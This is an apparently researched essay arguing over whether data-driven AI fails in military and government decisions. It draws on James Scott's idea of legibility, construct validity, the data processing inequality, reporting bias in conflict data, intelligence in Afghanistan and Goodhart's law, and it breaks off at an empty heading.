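# The limits of datafication: why data-driven AI may fail in security and government

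## What datafication is, and the argument against relying on it

Datafication means recording things, people and events as data that can be counted, searched and modelled. States have kept registers, maps and censuses for centuries, and more recently they have begun to feed such data into data-driven AI, systems whose behaviour comes from recorded examples. Armies use these systems to assess threats and find targets, and welfare and border agencies use them to decide which claims and travellers to examine more closely. Critics doubt that records can capture enough of social and military life for such decisions, or that officials will notice when the records fall short.

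The word "datafication" became popular in 2013. *The Rise of Big Data* (Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, 2013) used it for a growing ability to express as data parts of the world that nobody had quantified before. In their book of the same year, quoted in *Datafication* (Mejias and Couldry, 2019), to datafy something is, more precisely, to express it in quantities so that it can be "tabulated and analyzed". Longitude and latitude did this for location long before satellite navigation. Shigeomi Koshimizu, a professor in Tokyo, and his team did it for the way people sit. They measured the pressure a seated person exerts at 360 points of a car seat, indexed each point from zero to 256, and in a trial told a handful of people apart with 98 per cent accuracy.

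Digitisation is a narrower process than datafication. It converts content that already exists on paper or film into ones and zeros that a computer can read. A historian who wants every baptism of 1840 from a scanned parish register still has to read it line by line, because the computer can sort the entries only after someone has put name, date and place into separate fields. Someone also has to choose those fields, a point Mejias and Couldry stress. They argue that people produce data by abstracting the world into categories and measures, so data do not occur naturally. They cite the geographer Rob Kitchin's suggestion to replace "data", Latin for what is given, with "capta", what someone has captured.

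### From a bridge to a decision

Suppose a highway agency wants to know which of its bridges to repair first. Before anyone visits a bridge, the agency must define the category "bridge", including whether culverts and footbridges count, and decide which parts to assess separately. An inspector then observes a bridge on one day, in one kind of weather, from wherever she can safely stand. She records less than she notices. Her form has fields for the condition of the deck, beams and supports, each rated from 0 to 9, so she gives the deck a 6. She is also uneasy about a noise under heavy lorries, but can record that only if the form has a remarks box. The agency's database stores the bridge as a row with an identifier, coordinates, year of construction, daily traffic and the three condition ratings. If the database has no column for remarks, it will not include anything she wrote about the noise.

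Analysts then build a model by fitting a formula to the rows from past years and a list of the bridges that the agency later had to close in an emergency. The formula turns any row into a score, such as a 12 per cent chance of closure within five years. An official sets a threshold, perhaps 10 per cent, and sends crews to every bridge that scores above it. Someone who has only the score cannot recover the information that an earlier step left out.

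Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger list the reuse of old data for new purposes among the benefits of datafication. An army staff, for example, might use a highway agency's bridge inspection database to plan the movement of tanks. But a score fitted to years of ordinary traffic is little help in judging whether a bridge can carry a single crossing by a column of sixty-tonne vehicles, and no help in judging whether the defenders have mined the far pier. The staff needs different information from the highway agency, and the inspector had no reason to record it.

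New York City used data in this way to choose which buildings to inspect, an example Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger describe with some admiration. The city received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings, which are more likely to catch fire, and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office built a database of all 900,000 buildings, added records from 19 agencies (tax liens, utility cuts, ambulance visits, complaints about rodents) and compared it with five years of fire data. The recorded characteristics correlated with fire risk, but none of them caused fires. Inspectors had issued orders to vacate on 13 per cent of their visits, and with the new ranking the figure rose to 70 per cent. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and it counts orders rather than fires prevented. Even so, limited records that other agencies had collected for other purposes were good enough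 to choose which buildings to inspect, and inspectors still checked those buildings in person.

### How a model learns

The word "fit" in the bridge example covers the step that makes a system data-driven. An example is one past case, here a bridge's row, which one can write as a list of numbers x. A label is the known answer for that case, y: 1 if the agency closed the bridge, 0 if it did not. The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, and f(x) is its estimate. Training usually starts from arbitrary weights. The computer calculates an estimate for every example, measures how far each one lies from its label, averages the errors and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the average. Then it repeats the round, often many thousands of times. With squared error as the yardstick, the quantity it drives down over n examples is

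average error = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Image and language models have vastly more weights and use other yardsticks, but the procedure is the same in outline.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on rare cases. If 50 bridges in 10,000 fail, a model that predicts no failures is right 99.5 per cent of the time but worthless, because it misses all 50. Engineers can give rare cases more weight, but only if someone has thought of them and has enough examples. The labels are also records of what an agency did, and "closed by the agency" differs from "dangerous", so a district that closes bridges at the first crack will look worse in the data than one that neglects them.

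Engineers hold some of the data back to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples. They might train on 80 per cent of the rows and measure the error on the other 20 per cent. A low error on the held-out rows is evidence that the model has picked up regularities that extend beyond the cases it was fitted to. But those rows come from the same agency, inspectors and years as the training rows, so a good result gives no assurance about bridges in another country or a flood worse than any on file. If every inspector overlooked one kind of crack, it will be missing from both the training rows and the held-out rows, and the measured error will not reflect the omission.

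### Rules, scores, images, text

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that most critiques address AI in general, even though a fault in one type of system may not occur in another. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to the argument about datafication.

Outsiders can read hand-written rules ("close any bridge whose deck rates below 4"), and the rules cannot pick up faults from past examples because they involve no training. But they still depend on categories and records, and they go wrong in cases their writers did not foresee. A predictive score also depends on past labels. It is hard to check when it is issued, because the outcome has not happened yet and the official's response may change it.

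Image recognition is often easier to verify. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data* that if a classifier marks a shape as a tank, a soldier can check the sensor data. Facial recognition is harder to verify. Clearview AI claims to have 10 billion facial images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its matching service to Ukraine, but Wood and colleagues find its overall reliability unclear.

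Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text to produce text. These models can use reports and messages that were never entered into a form, such as the inspector's remark about the noise, which weakens one complaint about records. But Pfaff, who writes for the US Army War College, observes that when a model drafts a plan or an assessment of enemy intent, operators often have no available facts to check it against. Nobody can know in advance whether a course of action will work, and even a failed plan may have been the best one available.

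Decision-support systems gather data and offer assessments or options to a person who formally makes the decision. Wood and colleagues date them to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees, and say they have recently moved from hand-made rules to training on data. A single product may now contain every other kind of system. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. It applies image models to vehicles and structures and language processing to text. By Palantir's account, it also sends alerts under rules that users write and answers questions in plain English. An officer using such a product may struggle to tell which component caused an error.

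### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on these systems has four premises.

1. Recording loses information, and some of that information matters to the decision.
2. Models fail when the world departs from their data.
3. In security and government the world departs from the data often, partly because people respond to measurement.
4. Officials treat the outputs as knowledge.

The conclusion is that states which rely on such systems will make errors they cannot easily see. Lost information and a changing world are enough to predict errors, but a state could tolerate errors that its officials expected and looked for. The errors are hard to see because officials misplace their trust in the systems, so the conclusion depends heavily on a claim about government offices and the people in them.

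The argument against relying on datafication assumes that records lose information and that the lost information matters. The first claim is trivial, since every record, briefing and memory leaves things out. The second is contested, and New York's analysts did well with records that left out nearly everything about a building. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, assert that the missing information matters in targeting. They draw on the political scientist James Scott, who used the word "legibility" for the simplification of society into forms a central administration can read. They argue that sensors register what an enemy does, but that why he fights never enters the process. Their example is the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge, and whose work commanders arguably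 set aside as remote surveillance took over. Yet they concede that this knowledge "may or may not have been crucial to victory", so the example does not establish that the missing information mattered.

The claim that models fail outside their data restates the limit of held-out testing, though "fail" can mean anything from a slight loss of accuracy to nonsense. CEPA's *AI Would Have Failed to Protect Mosul* applies the claim to the Iraqi city's fall to the Islamic State group, arguing that AI can help in familiar and predictable situations but struggles in novel ones. Whether war is mostly novel is a separate question. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI thrives under institutional conditions that war may not provide, which is a reason to think it is. But the same article expects armies to use AI mainly in their more institutionalised settings, where the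 premise that war is novel is weaker. Opponents who react are a harder problem because, unlike a bridge under inspection, they can try to deceive the system. During the Vietnam War, US forces processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to attack North Vietnamese supply lines, and Barrett-Taylor and Wilde report that the enemy on the ground easily spoofed the system.

In the spring of 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN reported this from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with intercepted signals and misidentified the material. As Ynetnews' *AI error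 nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relates, the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered how the report had been produced. CNN could not establish what the ship carried or, as Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes, which chatbot the analyst had used. If the account is right, the format made a wrong guess look reliable, much as the premise about officials predicts. Officials did catch the error, though very late, which is evidence against the idea that such errors stay hidden.

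### Three strengths of the claim

People who endorse this argument may mean quite different things by it. The weakest version is that data-driven systems sometimes fail. One sound case is enough to prove this, and hardly anyone disagrees. Even Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, who are enthusiastic about big data, warned about organisations that read too much into numbers, and gave the body counts of the Vietnam War as their example.

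A stronger claim is that the systems do worse than people given the same task. A list of machine failures alone cannot establish this, because the comparison also requires knowing how often analysts or caseworkers make mistakes with the same information and time. Psychologists have long made such comparisons, which they call clinical versus statistical prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues that covers fifty-six years of this research. For the Chinese ship, the fair comparison would be with analysts who read the same manifest and intercepts unaided, but the press accounts include no such comparison.

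The strongest claim is that systems built from past data must fail by their nature. Individual cases cannot settle this, because a failure may reflect only the limits of a given year's models. The claim needs an argument that there is something no such system could do, whatever its size. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen attempt this for military command, which they think requires abduction, or reasoning from a surprising fact to the hypothesis that would best explain it. Neil Renic, who writes on the ethics of war, thinks optimism about AI in decisions to use force is largely misplaced because of "inescapable limits of foresight". But a limit on foresight itself would also apply to generals and ministers, so it is a reason for caution about war but not for preferring a human forecaster to a machine.

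### Who presses the argument and who resists it

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde hold that Western armies increasingly fight a digital representation of the enemy and mistake precision for accuracy. They compare this to owning a fine Swiss watch that is set three hours slow. Lucy Suchman, in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* (Issues in Science and Technology), rejects the idea that AI can cure the fog of war. She also objects that the US and allied militaries do not publish what outsiders would need to judge whether threat predictions are valid. On the civil side, Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply the social-science concept of validity to predictive tools and ask whether a given prediction is a legitimate task in the first place.

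Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take a position between the camps. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), they expect cheap machine prediction to make human judgement more valuable. Pfaff disputes the strongest claim because he thinks AI is particularly useful for abduction. In his invented example, a model flags an odd dispersion of armoured vehicles, soldiers guess that it may be a feint or a screen for something valuable, and the model helps them search for signs of either. Because the soldiers supply the hypotheses, the example supports a claim about people and machines working together, which Hunter and Bowen could largely accept.

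The Pentagon has gone furthest in the other direction. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, ordered its components to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of the seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another gives about three million staff access to leading commercial models through a platform the department had opened a month earlier (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, and suppliers should deliver new models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that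 is not in statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

*January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a companion order that treats data-driven decision-making as fundamental to advantage in war. In April, the Department of the Air Force followed with its own plans in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. None of this rebuts the four premises. The Department of War judged that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and a critic could grant every premise and still have to answer that judgement. The memorandum also counts operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations as a core American asset. Much of that data comes from campaigns against insurgents, and testing on held-out rows from the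 same campaigns cannot show how far it would carry over to a war with a state such as China.

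## What is lost when life and war become records

The bridge inspector's unease about a noise under heavy lorries, which the record left out, may have had no bearing on the bridge's safety. Critics of datafication therefore need to show cases where the missing information would have changed a decision, and give some reason to expect such cases in war and government.

### The forest and the price of tin

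Rinehart (2024) recounts in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* that James Scott arrived at the idea of legibility after decades of studying how people in Southeast Asia resisted authority. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott described how governments introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers so that officials could tax and conscript people they had never met. His opening example is the scientific forestry of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The state wanted to know how much money its forests would bring in. Surveyors' assistants walked through a sample plot in a line, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every trunk. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size stood in the plot. Foresters calculated the amount of timber using tables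 of the wood in a standard tree. The tables left out the fodder, resin, game and medicinal plants that villagers took from the forest, as well as whatever kept the soil fertile.

None of this mattered for estimating timber sales, but it mattered once foresters replanted to match the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows. The first crop did very well on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second did worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent. Because spruce grows slowly, the damage took about a century to become obvious.

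The survey was adequate for its purpose, and the harm came from treating it as a complete description of a forest. Scott thought that states tend to make this mistake, and that they try to "shape a people and a landscape that will fit their techniques of observation". Horning quotes this passage in *The slovenly wilderness* and applies it to AI companies. But in Scott's worst cases, legibility led to disaster only in combination with planners who had great faith in their own designs, a state strong enough to impose them and a society too weak to resist.

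Legibility can also help the people a state observes. *Border fortification and legibility* (2025) uses administrative records of violence and a NATO-commissioned survey to examine the fortification of Afghanistan's borders. Fortification helped the government collect information, which improved security and led civilians to rely more on state forces. It also disrupted the informal trade that border communities lived on, which encouraged smuggling, bribery and local opposition.

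Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central economic planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as the knowledge of a shipper who makes his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

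Hayek argued that prices let people with local knowledge coordinate. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and thousands of people use less tin, although hardly any of them know why. A price leaves out far more than a forester's table does, and Hayek admired it for that reason. His essay therefore supports the critics' claim that local knowledge does not reach the centre, but it also gives a strong example of a drastic simplification that serves people well. Some of what his shipper knew in 1945 is now in booking systems and ship-tracking databases, so the limits of what can be recorded have shifted.

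### Measuring what nobody can observe

Officials often want to know things that nobody can observe directly, such as how dangerous a prisoner is or whether a village supports the government. Social scientists call these things constructs and infer them from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures what they meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They argue that many harms attributed to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it.

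Even height requires assumptions, as they point out, such as whether shoes count. If someone measures a person's true height h several times, each reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in reading n. When the errors are as likely to be high as low, they cancel out, and the average of many readings approaches h. But suppose the figures come from dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate their height and men exaggerate more. If the average exaggeration is b, the average of the readings approaches h + b, however many profiles someone collects. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' work, puts the distinction in standard terms: random errors are a problem of reliability and systematic errors a problem of validity. A larger dataset helps only with reliability.

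A measurement can also be wrong when every entry is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period and treated the total as one month's pay. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall in the same period, and the system would then cut her benefit as if she earned £2,000 a month.

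The criminal justice example in "The limits of datafication" is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. This definition counts mistaken arrests as reoffending and leaves out crimes, such as an unsolved burglary, that never lead to an arrest.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in search rankings, condenses them into short questions. The table applies these questions to the number of attacks in a village, which armies have often used to measure how firmly the government controls it.

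| Aspect of validity | Question | Attack counts as a measure of government control |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since people expect fighting where the government is weak |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, it omits who collects taxes and settles disputes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | An analyst could compare it with where officials dare to travel |
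| Discriminant | What else does it pick up? | The number of patrols, because troops who stay in barracks are harder to ambush |
| Predictive | Does it predict what the construct should affect? | An analyst could check it against later tax receipts |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Control should weaken far from garrisons, so the counts should rise there |
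| Consequential | What happens when people rely on it? | Commanders may leave quiet villages alone when insurgents hold them |

### A hundred quiet villages

Suppose a district has a hundred villages, and none of them reported an attack last year. The government holds fifty, and insurgents hold the other fifty so firmly that they have no need to attack anyone. An analyst wants to train a model to predict which side holds a village from the number of attacks there, and she somehow has the correct answer for every village in her training data.

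The data don't help her, because every village has the same input, zero, and a model that gives one answer for each input must give them all the same answer. If it answers "government", it will be right about fifty villages and wrong about fifty, and guessing at random will do no better on average. She could add ten more years of zeros, or another thousand villages of the same kind, and still be right only half the time. An analyst who takes few attacks as a sign of government control does just as badly and may not notice, because she will report the whole district as safe. American advisers who rated hamlets in Vietnam faced a similar difficulty.

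Now suppose she also sends people to find out whether each village's government schoolteacher sleeps there at night. The teacher does in 45 of the 50 villages that the government holds, and in 5 of the 50 that insurgents hold. If she classifies a village as government-held when the teacher stays overnight and insurgent-held otherwise, she will be right about 45 villages on each side, or 90 out of 100.

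The improvement depends on visits, and the villages where the answer matters most are the most dangerous to visit. If her people reach only 20 villages, she can expect to be right about 18 of them and half of the other 80, for a total of 58 out of 100.

In this example, a new observation helped, and the person making the final assessment contributed nothing. Once someone has recorded where the teacher sleeps, a one-line rule can make the assessment, and a model could use the observation as well as an officer could. The example is often persuasive as an argument for human judgement, but its case against attack counts is also a case for collecting different data.

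### The limit in symbols

Information theory has a general result about situations like this one. Mutual information, written I(X;D), is the average amount by which learning D reduces someone's uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let X be the state of the world, D the data and Y the output of a model. If the world reaches the output only through the data, the data processing inequality holds:

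I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;D)

The output cannot carry more information about the world than the data did. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what D and Y together reveal about X, depending on which one comes first, and they must give the same total:

I(X;D) + I(X;Y|D) = I(X;Y) + I(X;D|Y)

The term I(X;Y|D) is the information about the world that the output adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero because the output depends on the world only through the data. The term I(X;D|Y) is what the data add for someone who already has the output, and it cannot be negative. So I(X;D) is at least as large as I(X;Y).

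There is one bit of uncertainty about which side holds a village, since the odds are even. The attack counts never vary, so they provide zero bits of information about it, and a model that uses only those counts can't provide any either. The answer to the question about the teacher provides about 0.53 bits.

A large language model may have been trained on histories of other insurgencies, which show that rebels seldom attack places they already rule. Those histories also bring information about the world into the model's output, so they must count as part of D if such information is to reach the output only through D. The model could warn the analyst not to find the zeros reassuring, which would be useful, but it would not tell her which fifty villages to worry about.

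Within the limit set by the inequality, software can still make a great difference by finding information in the data that people have not used. New York's building records, for example, held clues to fire risk long before analysts combined them. The limit applies to people as well as machines, so a general who reads the same table as the software has an advantage only if he has been to the villages or can talk to someone who has.

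A record can leave out information without harm. Someone who wants to know whether a coin is fair can toss it a hundred times and write down only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses has no bearing on the question. If she later suspects that somebody swapped the coin halfway through, she will need the order. Let Z be whatever the decision depends on. The loss is harmless when I(Z;D) = I(Z;X), meaning that the record D contains as much information about Z as the world X does.

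Statisticians call such a record sufficient. In practice, officials can accept less, because missing information matters only if it would have changed what they did. A commander who has already decided to send a patrol to every quiet village does not need to ask about the teacher first. For the same reason, a crude database was good enough for New York's inspectors, who needed only a rough order for their visits.

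### Attacks that reach the news

The counts in the village example were at least correct. Real counts of violence often come from news reports, and reporters hear about some attacks more easily than others. Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks, but journalists learn of 60 in the district with mobile phone coverage and 30 in the district without it. A researcher who relies on the news will conclude that the district with coverage is twice as violent, and more years of news will make her more confident in this mistake.

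This possibility threatened a well-known finding. In 2013 Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach reported that African areas with mobile phone coverage had more organised violence. *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?*, in Popular Science, quoted estimates that coverage raised the probability of a conflict event by between 50 and nearly 300 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The link could arise because phones help rebels to organise or because they help journalists to find out what rebels have done.

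In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) tested whether phone coverage increases violence or only makes it more likely to be reported. He used a military dataset covering almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and checked which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks were more likely to make the news where there was phone coverage, as Weidmann (2015) explained in a summary before publication. In the news data, phones seemed to increase violence, but the effect vanished when he used the military's records. For places without phone coverage, the news data often showed peace where there had been violence.

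Africa had no such military record, so he devised an indirect test. An attack that kills twenty people will make the news with or without phones, but a minor ambush may not. If reporting explains the apparent effect of phones, the effect should shrink as attacks become deadlier, and it did shrink in the African data.

Others dispute how large the bias is. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied with variations on this test in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), and the results in their appendix, which orders events by deaths differently, do not suggest reporting bias. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* used the precision of an event's recorded date as a sign of how well journalists had covered it, and found that communication technology made only a very small difference in Africa between 2008 and 2010. The Afghan comparison is stronger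 evidence than either side's African tests because it compares the news with another record of the same attacks. But soldiers do not see everything either, and Weidmann writes only that their data "supposedly" avoid the problem. His published abstract attributes the effect "partly" to reporting, which is more cautious than the summary.

If a state trains a warning system on news of past attacks, even a moderate bias of this kind would tend to make the system rate remote districts as calmer than they are. Governments can also distort the record on purpose. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a government that decides whether to admit killing civilians when it knows that an outside organisation may investigate. In their model, the number of deaths the government admits depends on the risk of exposure as well as the actual number.

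### What NATO knew about rural Afghanistan

NATO is often said to have missed the Taliban's mobilisation of the Afghan countryside because it lacked local knowledge. Some of the best evidence comes from *Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010), published while Michael Flynn was intelligence chief of the NATO-led force. The paper called American intelligence "only marginally relevant" to the strategy after eight years of war. Analysts drew detailed diagrams of insurgent networks but could not say who owned the land or who held power in a district. An operations officer described his task force's understanding of its surroundings as "no more than fingernail deep".

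By 2012, biometric databases in Afghanistan held records of more than 2.5 million people, according to *Tracking and Targeting* (Karimi, 2025). Collecting one person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph took at least half an hour, while other soldiers stood guard. Soldiers could use these records to establish that a man at a checkpoint was the man a patrol had met two years earlier, but the records contained nothing about whom he would help. Some official records were false. The Afghan government's rolls listed more than 300,000 soldiers and police, but after the government fell, its last finance minister, Khalid Payenda, guessed that at most 40,000 to 50,000 had existed. Officials had invented the rest to collect their pay and supplies.

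Lindsay (2017) made a similar complaint about Iraq, where he served with an American special operations task force in Anbar province in 2007 and 2008. He found that the process of finding and striking alleged insurgents did little to clarify the province's politics and reinforced the narrow outlook the unit had brought with it.

Flynn and colleagues contrast this with the district of Nawa, in Helmand province, home to 70,000 farmers. In June 2009 its farmers would not make eye contact with foreign soldiers. In July, 800 Marines arrived, and their battalion sent its intelligence analysts to the companies in the villages. They learned that local elders resented the Taliban for giving their authority to young fighters and mullahs. The Marines worked with the district governor to restore a traditional council, and within five months bomb incidents had fallen by 90 per cent.

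That figure alone could mean that either side had won, as could the zeros in the village example. The Marines could take it as good news because the bazaar had filled up and farmers had begun chasing away men who were burying bombs. But the authors admit that Nawa also had a charismatic governor and one soldier or policeman for every fifty residents, so no one can say how much the local knowledge contributed.

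Rietjens (2023), in *NATO's Struggle for Intelligence in Afghanistan*, extends the criticism to the whole campaign, blaming the force's weak understanding of other cultures, its uneven relations with civilian organisations and its failure to question its own assumptions. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *The failure of intelligence in counterinsurgency*, makes a similar charge against the Afghan intelligence service, which was largely absent from the countryside and gathered most of its information in areas the government controlled. The service failed to foresee the Taliban's 2015 attack on the city of Kunduz.

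A witness who had travelled with several of the armies involved gave Canada's parliament a different explanation, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He said NATO's forces and intelligence services "chose to ignore" how serious the Taliban's resurgence was. If he is right, they had enough information but did not act on it, and better records would have changed little. There is good evidence that headquarters knew too little about rural Afghanistan, but these accounts, most of them written with hindsight, are not enough to settle whether that ignorance explains the Taliban's success.

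### People summarise too

Defenders of data-driven systems can reply that a human report also leaves things out, as any useful map must. In a passage that P2P Foundation reproduces in *Seeing the World Like a Platform*, the sociologist Petter Törnberg credits Scott himself with the point that any understanding of the world requires abstraction.

Flynn and colleagues give plenty of evidence for this reply. Soldiers and aid workers in Afghanistan wrote terabytes of reports, but little of it reached the regional commands. Some reports could not be sent because there was too little bandwidth, and others sat on hard drives that nobody else could open. Headquarters learned of the success in Nawa from American news outlets, and one of the authors had to fly there to get the full story. Human reports can also be wrong, not just incomplete. CEPA lists exaggerated reporting among the causes of the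 fall of Mosul.

The reply refutes the view that people pass on what they know intact, but it leaves out that people can go back and ask. In Nawa, each analyst radioed in at night and read out everything he had learned that day. The deputy intelligence officer typed up a single report, which certainly lost a good deal, and then gave the analysts a new list of questions. The first lists asked about roads and wells, and later ones about which villages were in dispute and whether people felt safer. The battalion decided what to record next based on what it had just failed to understand. A model that receives a fixed table cannot ask for more, although the staff using it can still send someone to look.

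Some sources will also speak only to a person. Outside the main cities, officers often needed months or years of meetings before Afghans trusted them enough to talk about the Taliban, according to the Atlantic Council article *US intel is now flying blind in Afghanistan*. A state that replaces such officers with sensors loses observations that no analysis can restore, and here the data processing inequality supports the critics most strongly. This is a reason not to cut back on people in the field, but it doesn't count against giving their reports to a machine.

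### When the record is text or an image

The more serious challenge to Scott's picture is that modern AI no longer needs tables. In *Artificial intelligence and the state*, Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025) argue that a government which relies on statistics has to choose categories such as age or occupation first, and then sort people into them. Neural networks can work from text, photographs and sensor readings, and they form their own categories during training. In an image model, early layers pick out edges and colours, and later layers combine these into shapes and eventually faces, so nobody has to write down what makes something a face. Törnberg and colleagues therefore accept Fourcade and Gordon's claim in *Learning Like a State* (2020) that the state no longer has to "flatten" society to make it legible.

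Amazon's recruiting software shows how a data-driven system can recover information that was removed from its data. Amazon trained the software on past applications and removed the applicants' gender, but the software still inferred gender from subtle cues and marked women down. The outcome was bad, but it also contradicts the assumption that information disappears once its column is deleted. A fact about a person or a village usually leaves traces in many places. In the hundred villages, satellite images of the market or records of when the phone mast goes dark might reveal as much as the question about the teacher. Critics who say that a record omits something important have to show that no other available record contains it.

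Language models also weaken the lesson of Afghanistan. Flynn and colleagues complained of field reports that headquarters never read, partly because it had too few staff and partly because the reports were scattered across incompatible networks. A language model can read any number of patrol notes and minutes of meetings with elders if it has access to them, so more datafication seems to be a remedy for that part of the problem.

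A language model cannot help with what nobody wrote down. The Nigerian news organisation HumAngle argues in *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand*, which discusses African conflicts, that where communities and their histories are poorly documented, the gaps carry over into the models. A place that journalists seldom reach will be as poorly covered in a model's training text as it is in a table of attacks. A model can use the Marines' observation that farmers avoided their eyes only because an officer thought it worth reporting.

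Categories also tend to return when the system produces its output. An army may feed a system video and intercepted conversations, but if it wants a threat score from one to ten, the system has to reduce everything to ten possible values. Someone must also decide what counts as a threat in the training examples. Törnberg and colleagues also expect governments to come under pressure to redesign their procedures so that they produce data a machine can analyse. They cite research on Norway's tax administration, which had plenty of data, much of it in the wrong format for AI. Changing tax forms to suit the software would be a small-scale version of what the foresters did with their spruces.

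The paper is concerned more with politics than with accuracy. A citizen can object to a category on a census form because she can read it. When a neural network treats people differently based on a combination of thousands of learned features, she has nothing comparable to dispute, and officials may be unable to name the features either. The paper presents these shifts as hypotheses and compares idealised versions of statistics and AI, which overlap in practice. But if the hypotheses are right, governments may keep much more of what Scott feared they would lose, and the people they govern may find it harder to see what that is.

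## When a measure becomes the goal

An organisation can make a reliable measure less reliable by basing decisions on it. Suppose a police force notices that streets are safer around stations that solve a larger share of their cases, and starts promoting commanders based on that share. Commanders can then raise their share by pursuing easy cases and discouraging people from reporting difficult ones. The share rises at every station, but headquarters can no longer learn much from it about how safe the streets are.

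The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually state Goodhart's law more simply: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the American psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. Campbell's law is that the more officials rely on a social indicator for their decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In the police example, headquarters gets a less reliable number, and the victims of difficult crimes get less help.

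### Four ways to break the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

Regressional effects arise because selecting for high scores on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that recruits on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a country is unlikely to be its best player.

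Extremal effects appear when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed how it relates to what it stands for. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above a certain speed. An insurer who learned from ordinary weather how measured wind relates to damage will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In a causal effect, the organisation's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. An energy company can use wind records to choose a site for windmills, but if it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the records no longer apply.

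Adversarial effects come from other people pursuing their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. An enemy can exploit a proxy, and so can an army's own officers, who know what their superiors hope to read.

Manheim and Garrabrant think these effects matter more the harder an organisation optimises its proxy, so they expect the effects to be especially important for AI.

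### Why the best scorers disappoint

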